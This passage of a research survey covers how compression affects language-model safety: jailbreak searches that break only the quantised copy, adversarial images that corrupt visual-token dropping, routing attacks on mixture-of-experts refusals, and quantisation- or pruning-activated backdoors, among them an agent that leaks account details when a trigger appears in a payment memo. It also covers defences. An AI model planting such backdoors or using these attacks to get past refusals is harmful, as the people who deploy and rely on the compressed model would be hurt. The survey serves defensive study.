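PrecisionDiff's two-part objective makes disagreements easier to find. On Llama-2, PrecisionDiff succeeded on 68% of requests, while ordinary GCG produced a disagreement on only 8%. GCG's objective covers only jailbreaking one version, not keeping the other refusing.

Agnihotri and colleagues tried something harder, which was to find one piece of text that would work on many requests. Their objective was:

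minimise over s the sum over requests of [ max(0, ℓ₄ − α) + λ · max(0, β − ℓ₁₆) ]

Here ℓ₄ and ℓ₁₆ measure how unlikely the 4-bit and 16-bit versions are to begin by agreeing to a request. The first term becomes zero once the 4-bit version is likely enough to agree, and the second term becomes zero once the 16-bit version is unlikely enough to agree, so the search can concentrate on requests where it has not yet succeeded. The researchers chose the text using 24 requests and tested it on 426 others with Qwen3-4B.

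| Version | Judge model, no added text | Judge model, added text | Refusal phrases, no added text | Refusal phrases, added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35.9% | 32.6% | 38.3% | 44.6% |
| 4-bit | 44.1% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 80.1% |

The percentages are the share of harmful requests answered. According to the judge model, the added text made the 4-bit version answer only nine more requests. The gap between the versions grew from 8.2 to 13.6 points mainly because the 16-bit version refused more often. With the added text, at least 58 requests got a harmful answer from the 4-bit version but not from the 16-bit one, compared with at least 35 without it.

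The check for refusal phrases shows a much bigger effect because it counts any reply without such a phrase as compliance. The added text often made the 4-bit version's replies sound willing without adding much harmful content. In a sample of 64 requests, the number of 4-bit replies that began with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37, while the number of 16-bit replies that opened with a refusal rose from 14 to 33. Wang and colleagues also judged success by the opening phrases, so PrecisionDiff's success rates may be inflated in the same way.

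### Why the studies disagree

Two of the studies tested Qwen3-4B. Prosvirnin and colleagues found no increase in harmful replies at 4 bits, while Agnihotri and colleagues found increases of 4.3 and 8.2 points in their two tests without added text. The studies used different requests, judges and quantisation methods. Agnihotri and colleagues rounded weights to evenly spaced values, while Prosvirnin and colleagues used NF4, a format whose 16 values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.

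How a test is run and judged can change the measured rate of harmful answers more than quantisation does. Agnihotri and colleagues ran two tests using the same collection of harmful requests, but the 16-bit Qwen3-4B appeared to answer 14.7% of them in one and 35.9% in the other. The tests used different judge models, and the first also placed five examples before each request. This 21-point gap is larger than any change they saw from quantising the model.

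A list of refusal phrases can also miss safe replies. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers had trained to offer safe alternatives instead of refusing flatly. It typically began by explaining that the request was illegal, wording that was not on the list, so its measured refusal rate was 0%. An automatic grader marked 34.5% of its replies as harmful, but the researchers suspect that the grader mistook some of the longer safe answers for harmful instructions.

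Incoherent replies can also make safety scores misleading. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, an 8-bit method called SmoothQuant left Gemma-7B producing only invalid or irrelevant text, yet automatic classifiers scored the attacks on it as 100% successful on two benchmarks. A grader that checks for usable harmful instructions could make the opposite mistake and count a broken model as safe. Testers can avoid both errors by counting incoherent replies separately.

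To check whether his results depended on the judge model, Kadadekar had a second, stronger model relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first model's on 89.9% of them, and none of the copies he had flagged as dangerous changed category. Judging errors therefore probably don't explain the large losses he found, though they may affect the exact numbers.

Model size may explain some of the remaining differences. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusals by 62 to 68 points in Llama-3.2-1B, 21 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B and 12 to 16 in Mistral-7B. The models come from different developers, so the pattern is only suggestive. None of the models named here has more than 13 billion weights, and the results may not apply to much larger ones.

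Attempts to detect lost refusals from a model's activations, without judging its replies, have not worked well so far. Kadadekar measured the direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and found that it was nearly the same before and after quantisation (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in copies that had stopped refusing. Prosvirnin and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B's activations separated dangerous requests from safe ones slightly less well at 4 bits, yet its share of harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8%.

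Changes in the wording of refusals were a better warning sign. Copies that had lost refusals tended to give longer remaining ones, with more varied openings. Kadadekar combined four such measures into a score that flagged all ten dangerous copies and cleared 23 of the 45 quantised ones. He chose the cut-off using the same copies, so it would need recalibrating for other models.

### Protecting refusals during quantisation

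Al Hakim and colleagues propose keeping the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and quantising the rest. They score each weight θ by:

score(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_general(θ)

Each I is the average squared gradient of a loss, so it is large if a small change to the weight would strongly affect the model's behaviour. I_safe uses harmful requests and I_general uses ordinary ones. With β = 1, a weight with I_safe = 0.9 and I_general = 0.2 scores 0.7. A weight with I_safe = 1.0 and I_general = 0.9 scores 0.1, because it matters almost as much for general ability as for safety. The researchers add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and quantise the others with AWQ.

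For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of safe replies from 9.6% to 66.1% in Korean and from 24.7% to 89.1% in Arabic. But the full-precision model scored only 15.2% and 31.9%, so preserving its behaviour can't explain the improvement. The remaining rounding may have made the model more likely to refuse requests in general. Testing it on harmless requests that sound dangerous would help check this.

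The protection also loses much of the memory saving. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight. That is more than FP8 uses, and FP8 lowered Llama's share of safe replies by at most 1.5 points in any of the three languages. Protecting only 20% of the weights reduces the average to 6.4 bits. On two English benchmarks, that version answered 4.8% and 6.7% of harmful requests, compared with 6.0% and 9.0% for ordinary AWQ.

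Le's *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* proposes a different repair, which moves the weights back towards combinations associated with safe behaviour after quantisation. Neither method guarantees that a quantised model will resist a direct jailbreak, and Al Hakim and colleagues did not test theirs against adaptive jailbreaks.

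## What can go wrong when a model drops part of its computation at run time?

When what a model skips depends on the input, an attacker who controls the input can influence what gets skipped. Researchers have made vision-language models discard the parts of a picture needed to answer correctly, so the models answered wrongly with compression on and correctly with it off. It is less clear how much refusals in mixture-of-experts models depend on which parts of the network run.

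Pruning removes the same weights for every input, so a tester can attack the one network that remains. The models in this section keep all their weights but skip different computations depending on the input, and sometimes on server load, so there is no single compressed network to test.

### How a model ranks and drops image tokens

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers called a visual token, and a language model processes these tokens together with the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, uses 576 visual tokens per image. The language model's attention step compares every token with every other, so halving the number of tokens cuts the work in that step to about a quarter.

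*A Comprehensive Study on Visual Token Redundancy* (2025) lists several ways to reduce the number, including pooling neighbouring tokens, merging similar ones and keeping those with the most attention. FastV, a well-known attention-based method, drops low-attention tokens after an early layer. Its successors include PyramidDrop, which removes tokens in stages, according to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026). These methods typically score visual token j by:

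sⱼ = average over the chosen text tokens i of aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from text token i to visual token j. The model keeps the tokens with the highest scores and discards the rest. The retention rate is the share of tokens it keeps.

Suppose four tokens score 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, and a compressed model keeps the two highest. An attack that swaps the middle two scores changes each by only 0.02. This barely affects a model that uses all four tokens, but the compressed model now drops the second token.

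### The attack on the ranking

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, first added random noise to images. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, the noise lowered accuracy more when the model kept fewer tokens. They then gave the model the noisy image but forced it to keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean one. Accuracy returned almost to normal, so most of the loss came from keeping the wrong tokens.

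Their attack, CAA, has the same aim as the differential attacks on fixed compressed models:

maximise over permitted δ: D(compressed answer, original answer) − λ · D(full answer, original answer)

D measures how much two answers differ, and both new answers are for the altered image x + δ. Keeping or dropping a token is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so CAA targets the token scores instead. For each pair of an unimportant token ℓ and an important token m, it tries to reduce −log σ(s_ℓ − s_m), where σ is the logistic function. This term is small when the unimportant token has the higher score. CAA alters only the patches that originally ranked low, so a model that keeps every token still has the useful evidence. CAA also makes the promoted tokens less informative.

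The table shows accuracy on POPE with FastV and a perturbation budget of 32/255. With all tokens and no attack, LLaVA scored 97.8% and Qwen2.5-VL 95.5%.

| Model and tokens kept | Compressed, no attack | All tokens, attacked | Compressed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 50% | 95.2% | 90.0% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA, 20% | 88.4% | 92.0% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA, 10% | 74.0% | 96.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 50% | 93.3% | 81.7% | 37.9% |
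| Qwen2.5-VL, 20% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 10% | 78.5% | 91.1% | 10.8% |

A score of 6.1% is surprisingly low for yes-or-no questions, since guessing should get about half right. Perhaps the correct answer was usually "yes" and the model answered "no" when it could no longer detect the object.

CAA's success, like DIVA's, is not evidence that compression removed any robustness, because the full model was also easy to fool. An ordinary attack computed on the uncompressed LLaVA lowered its accuracy on POPE to 12.1% with all tokens and 12.7% with FastV. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as robust without compression, but this holds only for random noise and for CAA, which is designed not to affect the full model.

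The main attack requires the model's weights, the question, and the layer and rate of compression, though a rough guess at the layer and rate can be enough. When LLaVA dropped tokens at layer 2 but the attack targeted layer 8, the share of accuracy that survived the attack still differed by 41 points with and without compression, down from 70.

Another version of the attack works without access to the target model or its settings. It adds a border to the image and uses a different model to find the border's pattern. The average gap was 30 points. However, the border takes up about 30% of the image patches and its pixels can change by any amount, so the attack is closer to an adversarial patch than to a small perturbation.

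None of the tested defences worked well. Removing the regions the model ranked highest raised accuracy under attack with compression from 33.7% to 66.9%, but lowered accuracy on clean images with compression from 84.1% to 65.5%. Removing regions at random raised accuracy under attack only to 40.4%. Detectors that looked for changes in the model's predictions did about as well as guessing, because the attack leaves predictions without compression mostly unchanged.

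### Smaller changes and less access

Zhang, Liu and colleagues published another attack, CAGE, also in January 2026. It is designed to corrupt the tokens most likely to survive compression, without the attacker knowing how many the model will keep. Two papers from September 2026 compared CAGE and CAA with new attacks at much smaller budgets.

*Still There, No Longer Seen* introduced CIRA, which needs access only to the vision encoder. The attacker does not know the question, the compression method or the exact number of tokens kept. CIRA's objective is:

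maximise over permitted δ: correlation(new scores, old ranking reversed) − λ · drift

The first term pushes important tokens down the ranking and unimportant ones up. Drift measures how much the contents of the displaced tokens change, so keeping it small helps the full model answer correctly. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 on three datasets with four compression methods and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

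| Attack | Fails with all tokens | Fails only with compression |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 50.2% | 5.9% |
| CAA | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| CIRA | 6.9% | 20.4% |

The last column counts an image only if the model answered correctly both with and without compression before the attack. CIRA's figure rose from 12.0% when the model kept 192 tokens to 28.8% when it kept 32. CAGE mostly made the model fail with or without compression, so it is a poor differential attack.

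CAA did far worse here than in its original tests, even with FastV, the method those tests mainly used. The smaller budget is a likely reason. The researchers also used the same altered image for every compression setting, which put CAA at a disadvantage because its designers tuned it to a known setting.

To check that the choice of tokens caused the failures, they took images that failed only under compression and swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for discarded ones. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the answers, and swaps chosen using the right answer corrected 42.0%. The second method is not a defence, because a real system doesn't know the right answer, but the results show that the discarded tokens often held the necessary evidence.

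One proposed defence shifts the picture by a few pixels, ranks the tokens in four such versions, and keeps those with the best average rank. With one compression method, VisionZip, it reduced failures that occurred only under compression from 18.2% to 3.4%. An adaptive attack that optimised over the same four versions raised them to 12.7%, compared with 17.0% for the same attack without the defence. Processing four versions of each picture also uses up some of the time that compression saves.

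Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, used an even smaller budget, 2/255, on LLaVA. Their attack, FATA, lowers the encoder's attention to the 64 most important tokens while keeping their contents similar. On LLaVA it needs only the vision encoder, but Yan and colleagues had to adapt it for the two newer models. These are the average accuracies on four sets of questions:

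| Model | Tokens kept | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | All | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64 of 576 | 83.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | All | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | One third | 80.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1/9 or 1/18 | 65.1% | 48.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | All | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | One third | 86.0% | 75.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1/9 or 1/18 | 66.4% | 52.5% |

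At the lowest retention rates, Qwen3.5 lost about 24 points from compression alone, more than it then lost from the attack. Few developers would accept that loss, so the results at one-third retention are probably more relevant in practice.

Yan and colleagues also report that FATA made the compressed LLaVA fail on 22.1% of the images that it would otherwise have got right and that the full model still got right under attack. But a version of FATA that only preserved the tokens' contents, without trying to change their ranking, reached 14.5%. Much of FATA's effect may therefore come from compressed models being sensitive to almost any small change. CAA reached 15.7%, barely more than this version. There is stronger evidence that CIRA works by changing the ranking, because removing the term that reverses the ranking cut the failures it caused on VisionZip from 18.2% to 3.7%.

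Detectors did not reliably catch FATA. Three detectors, each set to flag 5% of harmless images, caught 2.4%, 13.4% and 49.7% of the attacked ones. The best one monitored activations throughout the model, and the researchers had fitted it on examples from a simpler version of FATA.

### Dropping tokens can also make a model safer

Images can help an attacker get around a model's refusals, so dropping some of the visual tokens might restore those refusals. Gu, Cui and colleagues tested this on three existing collections of jailbreak images in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026). They dropped the visual tokens that received the least attention from later words in the prompt, on the theory that these tokens fit badly with what the language model learned from text. For Qwen2.5-VL, the average refusal rate rose from 20.4% to 33.7%. Dropping the best-fitting tokens instead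 greatly reduced refusals.

FastV also drops low-attention tokens, but its effect on the same model was inconsistent. Refusals fell from 19.0% to zero on one collection and rose from 8.5% to 29.8% on another. One difference is that FastV drops tokens after an early layer, while Gu and colleagues found that dropping them around the middle of the network worked best. They chose the layer and drop rate by trying many combinations on separate validation data. Their method also relies on attention scores, so an attacker might be able to manipulate its token ranking too. Tests on existing jailbreak images do not show whether this is possible.

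### Does refusal depend on routing?

In a mixture-of-experts language model, a small network called the router scores each layer's blocks of weights, the experts, for every token and runs only the top few:

output = sum over the chosen experts i of rᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h)

Here h is the layer's input for that token, Eᵢ is an expert and rᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. If only some experts have learned to refuse, a harmful request that reaches other experts might get an answer. Some attacks weaken refusals by steering the router.

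*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that routers sort requests mainly by topic, and that refusal happens inside whichever experts handle the topic. To test this, the researchers ran models on both a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request and compared the experts used. They also added refusal-inducing text to harmless coding and translation tasks. The table shows how many of the eight most-used experts in each layer were the same.

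| Comparison | Shared experts, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Refusing and answering the same harmful request (three models) | 7.2 to 7.9 |
| Refusing two different harmful requests (three models) | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| Coding tasks, with and without the refusal text | 7.0 |
| Translation tasks, with and without the refusal text | 7.7 |
| Coding and translation tasks, both with the refusal text | 2.9 |

For the third probe, they rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording, for example, changing a plan to ruin a city into a plan to build one. The difference in routing, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero means identical), was 0.10 within these pairs and about 0.23 between unrelated requests.

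The probes are good evidence that topic matters most, but they do not rule out a role for routing. Removing the harmful intent changed the routing more than 40% as much as switching to an unrelated request did, and the paper lists only seven such pairs. For Qwen3-30B, refusing and answering shared 7.2 experts, not many more than the 6.7 shared by two different refusals. The counts also combine all the tokens in a passage, so they could hide a difference at the few tokens where the model begins to refuse.

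In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already found that routing can matter a great deal after further safety training. They trained OLMoE, a small open model, to resist three jailbreaks, then forced the trained model to use the original model's routing while it processed each prompt. If training had made the experts themselves safe, the model should have stayed safe. The table shows the share of harmless replies, with their own method, RASA, in the last two columns.

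| Jailbreak | Before training | Ordinary training | Ordinary, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Between half and three-quarters of the gain from ordinary training disappeared when the model went back to the old routing. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had partly learned to send jailbreaks to experts that were already safe. But the comparison somewhat favours RASA, which keeps the router fixed while it trains the experts, so they are trained under something close to the old routing. Ordinary training changes the experts and the router together, so using the new experts with the old routing could itself cause failures.

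RASA finds experts that run more often for a successful jailbreak than for the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses. It trains only those experts to refuse, then trains the router to route the jailbreak more like the plain request. Restoring the old weights in the repaired experts reduced the share of harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring them in the same number of randomly chosen experts reduced it only to 92%. An adaptive attack designed to avoid the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time after RASA and 60% after ordinary training.

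The repair did not always carry over to other jailbreaks. After training only against Persuasion, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless replies to all Persuasion prompts but to none of the FlipAttack prompts. Training against all three jailbreaks fixed this, but the model then refused 24% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 5%.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The weights that produce a refusal can be in the experts while the routing still determines whether the model uses them. RASET's probes mostly keep a request's wording close to the original, but a jailbreak may rewrite it completely, and a router that chooses experts by topic and wording could then choose different ones.

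### Making a model more expensive to run

An attacker may also want to undo the computational savings from compression. Some software quantises activations dynamically, using 8 bits for most of them and 16 bits for columns that contain unusually large values. QuantAttack (Baras, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) alters images so that a vision transformer produces many more of these large values. The model then does more of its computation at 16 bits, which takes more time, memory and energy.

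If 10 of 1,000 columns need 16 bits and the rest need 8, the average is 8.08 bits per value. If an attack raises the number of 16-bit columns to 500, the average rises to 12, which removes half of the intended saving. The model's answers can stay correct, so a test that measures only accuracy would not detect the attack.

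## Can a released model be built to misbehave only once it is compressed?

Researchers have built language models that pass tests at full precision and misbehave only after a user quantises or prunes them. In one experiment, a code-writing model produced secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision but only 2.8% after quantisation to 8 bits.

The attack works because people often test one version of a model and run another. An attacker uploads a tampered dense model to a site such as Hugging Face, perhaps with good benchmark scores to attract users. Someone tests it, finds nothing wrong, and compresses it to fit on a laptop. Researchers usually call this a quantisation-conditioned backdoor, though most versions need no secret trigger in the input. The attacker chooses the harm in advance, whereas the loss of refusals in some quantised models is accidental.

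### Many dense models, one compressed copy

If compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Suppose a model multiplies ten inputs, all equal to 1, by ten weights, and inserts an advertisement if the total exceeds 2.8. If every weight is 0.34, the total is 3.4 and the advertisement appears. The attacker then lowers every weight to 0.26. The dense total drops to 2.6, so the dense model no longer inserts the advertisement. But 0.26 still rounds to 0.3, so the compressed total stays at 3.0 and the compressed model still inserts it.

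In a real network, each of the billions of quantised weights has an interval like this, and any dense model whose weights all stay inside their intervals has the same compressed copy. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves, θ_bad, and then looks for a well-behaved model with the same copy:

minimise over θ the loss on good behaviour, subject to Q(θ) = Q(θ_bad)

The search can use projected gradient descent (PGD) on the weights instead of on an image, moving any weight that leaves its interval back inside. The quantiser Q maps every value in a weight's interval to the same compressed value, so the compressed copy stays exactly the same however long the search runs, and it keeps the hidden behaviour.

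It is less certain that a well-behaved model exists within those intervals. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two dense models with the same compressed copy can behave differently. They pick a weight that affects the output and move it within its interval, which changes the dense model's output but not the compressed copy. That change could be tiny, so it takes experiments to show whether the intervals leave enough room to hide serious misbehavior.

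An attacker who doesn't know which format the user will choose can target several. Suppose one format has a step of 0.18 and rounds every weight between 0.27 and 0.45 to 0.36. If a second format also rounds all weights between 0.27 and 0.35 to a single value, the attacker can move a weight within that range without changing its compressed value in either format. However, targeting both formats limits how far the attacker can change the weight.

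### From image classifiers to language models

*Qu-ANTI-zation*, by Hong and colleagues, and *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, by Tian, Suya and colleagues, introduced the idea in 2021 with attacks on image classifiers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) describes the usual aim, which is a dense classifier that labels every image correctly but, once quantised, gives the attacker's chosen label to any image that contains a trigger.

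*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) reports that early attacks trained the dense and quantised versions together. Ma and colleagues later argued that this was unstable and often left the quantised model with a weak attack, and they split the training into two stages. Egashira and colleagues extended the two-stage approach to language models and targeted three formats at once, one 8-bit and two 4-bit. The table shows how often the code each model wrote was free of the vulnerabilities they tested for.

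| Model | Original, dense | Attacked, dense | Attacked, 8-bit | Attacked, 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 26.6% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 22.2% |

For three of the four models, the attacked dense version wrote secure code more often than the original, so a security-minded user might have preferred it. Ordinary programming ability changed much less. On one standard test, Phi-2 scored 51.3% originally, 48.7% after the attack and about 42% to 44% once quantised. The security tests covered only the four kinds of vulnerability the training targeted, so they don't measure how insecure the code would be in general.

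These formats round by a fixed rule, which makes the intervals easy to calculate. GGUF's "k-quant" versions instead search for the scale that gives each small block of weights the least rounding error, as Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Changing one weight can therefore change the scale and the stored values of its neighbours, so simple intervals no longer guarantee the result. Egashira and colleagues nevertheless published an attack on GGUF in *Mind the Gap* (2025).

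### Stronger attacks on quantised models

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, made the hidden behaviour more reliable by training on the difference between harmful and harmless replies. While planting the behaviour, they minimise a loss whose main term is:

max(0, α · L_harmful − β · L_harmless + m)

Each L measures how unlikely the model is to give that kind of reply, and the term reaches zero once the harmful reply is likelier by a wide enough margin, set by m. To clean up the dense model, they swap the two kinds of reply and keep the weights within their intervals. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, with ranges covering one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats:

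| Hidden behaviour | Dense, new attack | Quantised, 2024 attack | Quantised, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.0% | 18.0–25.3% | 62.7–72.7% |
| Answering harmful requests | 2.5% | 82.1–88.9% | 93.9–96.2% |
| Inserting an advertisement | 0.0% | 22.9–24.9% | 69.4–75.7% |

Across four models, the highest success rates were 86.0%, 97.7% and 92.4% for the three behaviours. The figures for harmful requests may be too high, because Song and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The attack also affected the dense model. At full precision, the version of Llama built to answer harmful requests once compressed scored 45.0% on a truthfulness test, down from 51.5% for the original.

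Seo, Park and Park (2026) repeated the attack in *ReQOR* while testing defences, and their results varied more between models. After quantisation, Llama-3.2-3B refused 95.1% of harmless requests and Qwen2.5-3B refused 33.6%. In one case the attack was not hidden, because the dense Gemma-2-2B already answered 66.7% of harmful requests.

### What if the user chooses another format?

Dardini and colleagues tampered with two models that translate English into Ukrainian, so that the quantised versions would swap the labels for friend and foe in military messages. At full precision, neither model swapped any of the labels tested. After quantisation to NF4, one model swapped 85.0% of them and the other 82.3%.

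They then built attacks for an 8-bit format and tried them on three 4-bit formats that the attacker had not planned for.

| Translation model | 8-bit, as planned | NF4 | FP4 and INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

The 85.0% in the first test was for M2M100, so it apparently came from an attack designed for NF4. Choosing a format the attacker didn't expect can help, but it isn't reliable. A variant of the attack raised NLLB's figure under NF4 from 46.3% to 71.8%, and an attacker can also target several formats from the start.

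The exact numbers are uncertain. The researchers ran each experiment once, on artificial messages, with models of about a billion weights. NLLB's 8-bit version swapped 56.0% of labels in the first test and 84.0% in the second, so results may vary a lot between runs.

In some formats, the attacker can't treat weights separately. GPTQ, for example, adjusts weights to make up for the rounding errors in others, so a stored value depends on its neighbours. Liu and Yan (2026) found in *AGENTQ* that an attack built for three simpler formats succeeded 87% of the time under AWQ, which rounds each weight on its own, and never under GPTQ. But harmful behaviour can survive GPTQ, since the attack still worked when they applied GPTQ to the openly malicious model, before cleaning up the dense version.

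Some attackers may not need to publish a whole model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack hidden in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users add to a model they already trust. The attacker doesn't know which quantisation settings the user will choose.

### Agents that act on the hidden behaviour

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to send a payment, so it can do harm before anyone reads its output. When Liu and Yan applied the 2024 attack directly to agents, it damaged their ability to use tools. A quantised model typically made about five tool calls when the task needed one, which a user would probably notice.

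Their own attack, AgentQ, changes less of the network. They tested it on six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights and three kinds of malicious action, including calling the wrong tool and slipping extra text into a correct call. The attack also needs a trigger in the input, which never produced the malicious action at full precision but did so 76% to 100% of the time after quantisation. Those rates are for whichever of the three quantisation formats suited the attack best, so many users would face a lower rate.

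In a simulated banking task, the trigger was in a payment memo that the agent read. The quantised agent copied private account details into an outgoing payment in all 20 attempts for each secret tested, while the dense agent never did so in 100 attempts.

### Hiding behaviour behind weights that pruning removes

Pruning leaves the surviving weights where they are, at least in its simplest form, so an attack on it has to work differently. Suppose eleven connections carry the same input, x, to one neuron. One has a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have weights of −0.05:

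0.5x − 10 × 0.05x = 0

Suppose a neuron receives the same input x through eleven connections, one with weight 0.5 and ten with weight −0.05. In the dense model, these cancel and the input has no effect. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, so it deletes the ten small ones and leaves 0.5x. If the large weight carries a harmful behaviour, the small ones hide it until the user prunes them. If the user removes only five, half the effect appears.

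Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, apply this idea to language models. They put the harmful behaviour in weights that pruning will probably keep and the correction in weights it will probably remove. Unlike the quantisation attack, this attack has no guarantee, because the attacker has to guess which weights the user will remove.

They tested three pruning methods offered by vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size alone. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the strength of the signal that weight receives, measured on a sample of text called calibration data. In the toy example every connection receives the same signal, so Wanda would delete the same ten weights. SparseGPT uses a related score, then adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. The three scores rank weights similarly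 enough that, in most cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights that held the correction.

The attack covered five models and three behaviours. The highest success rates were 95.7% for answering harmful requests, 98.7% for refusing harmless ones and 99.5% for inserting a brand name. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the pruning method matters:

| Hidden behaviour | Not pruned | Magnitude, 20% sparse | Wanda, 50% sparse | SparseGPT, 50% sparse | SparseGPT, 2:4 sparse |
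|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 2.0% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 36.0% | 19.3% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 78.3% | 21.4% |
| Inserting a brand name | 0.1% | 94.3% | 98.8% | 34.0% | 4.7% |

SparseGPT's adjustments probably undo part of the attack. With 2:4 sparsity, the attacked Llama answered 19.3% of harmful requests, but an ordinary Llama pruned the same way answered 18.7%, so the attack had almost no effect. The attack worked better on the other two models in the main comparison, which answered 50.7% and 70.7% of harmful requests.

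Compressing the pruned model further didn't remove the behaviour. An attacked Qwen2.5-7B answered 76.7% of harmful requests after being pruned with Wanda to 2:4 sparsity, and still answered 69.3% after 4-bit quantisation.

### Testing the version that will run

The most direct defence is to run safety tests on the compressed model. Dardini and colleagues point out that this would have exposed the hidden behaviour in all their experiments. A user could also give the dense and compressed models the same prompts and look for large differences, though some differences are normal after compression.

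But a test can only find behaviour it provokes. A user who checks for harmful answers may not notice that a translation model swaps friend and foe. AgentQ is even harder to find, because the compressed agent mostly behaves normally without the trigger. Liu and Yan suggest comparing the model before and after compression while searching for possible triggers. Inspecting the weights didn't help, because their statistics matched those of a clean model to three or four significant figures.

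Proving that a compressed file came from the published dense model does not protect against a compression-activated attack, because the tampering is in the dense weights. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information for someone else to rebuild the file exactly. Better records would help catch someone who tampers with the compressed file itself, but if the dense weights were tampered with, an exact rebuild would reproduce the harmful file. A company that repackages popular models could spread one without knowing it.

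### Disturbing the weights before quantisation

Another defence is to add a little random noise to the dense weights before rounding them. In the toy example, each weight of 0.26 rounds up to 0.3. With noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, each weight falls below 0.25 about 40% of the time and rounds to 0.2 instead. The average rounded weight is then 0.26, so the ten weights add up to about 2.6 on average, as in the well-behaved dense model.

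In tests by Seo and colleagues, a moderate amount of noise stopped most of the older attacks. With a tenth as much noise, attacks still succeeded up to 47.6% of the time, while ten times as much badly damaged the models. A user who doesn't know whether a model is malicious has no known attack to test against when choosing how much noise to add.

QVec, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, pushes each weight away from the value it would round to:

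W′ = W − α · (Q(W) − W)

Rounding moves a weight of 0.26 up by 0.04. With α = 0.3, QVec first lowers the weight by 0.012 to 0.248, which then rounds to 0.2. This stops the attack but overcorrects, because the ten weights now add up to 2.0 instead of 2.6. QVec also overcorrects ordinary weights near a rounding boundary, which may explain why it lowered general-knowledge scores by about 5 to 11 points in Seo and colleagues' tests. But those tests used one fixed α for every model, while QVec's designers choose α separately for each model and report little loss.

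A newer attack by Zhan and colleagues gets around both defences by planting a few unusually large weights. Many formats set the step size from the largest weight in a block. If four-bit integers run up to 7 and the largest weight is 3.5, the step is 0.5. A weight of 0.5 then keeps its value, but weights of −0.05 all round to zero, as if the user had pruned them. Adding a little noise doesn't change this, because −0.05 would have to move by 0.2 before it rounded to anything else.

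Seo and colleagues' own defence, ReQOR, adds a correction to the quantised model. It feeds the same inputs to the dense and quantised versions of each layer, using ordinary prompts, and finds the directions in which their outputs differ most. It then restores the dense output in those directions:

repaired output = quantised output + P(dense output − quantised output)

P keeps only the chosen directions. The small version of ReQOR corrects 32 directions per layer, and the full version corrects all the observed directions. QuantGuard is a defence that chooses whether to round each weight up or down. The table's first results column covers Song and colleagues' attack on Llama-3.2-3B. The second averages eight successful cases of the large-weight attack on several models. The last column gives Llama's average general-knowledge score across the older attacks.

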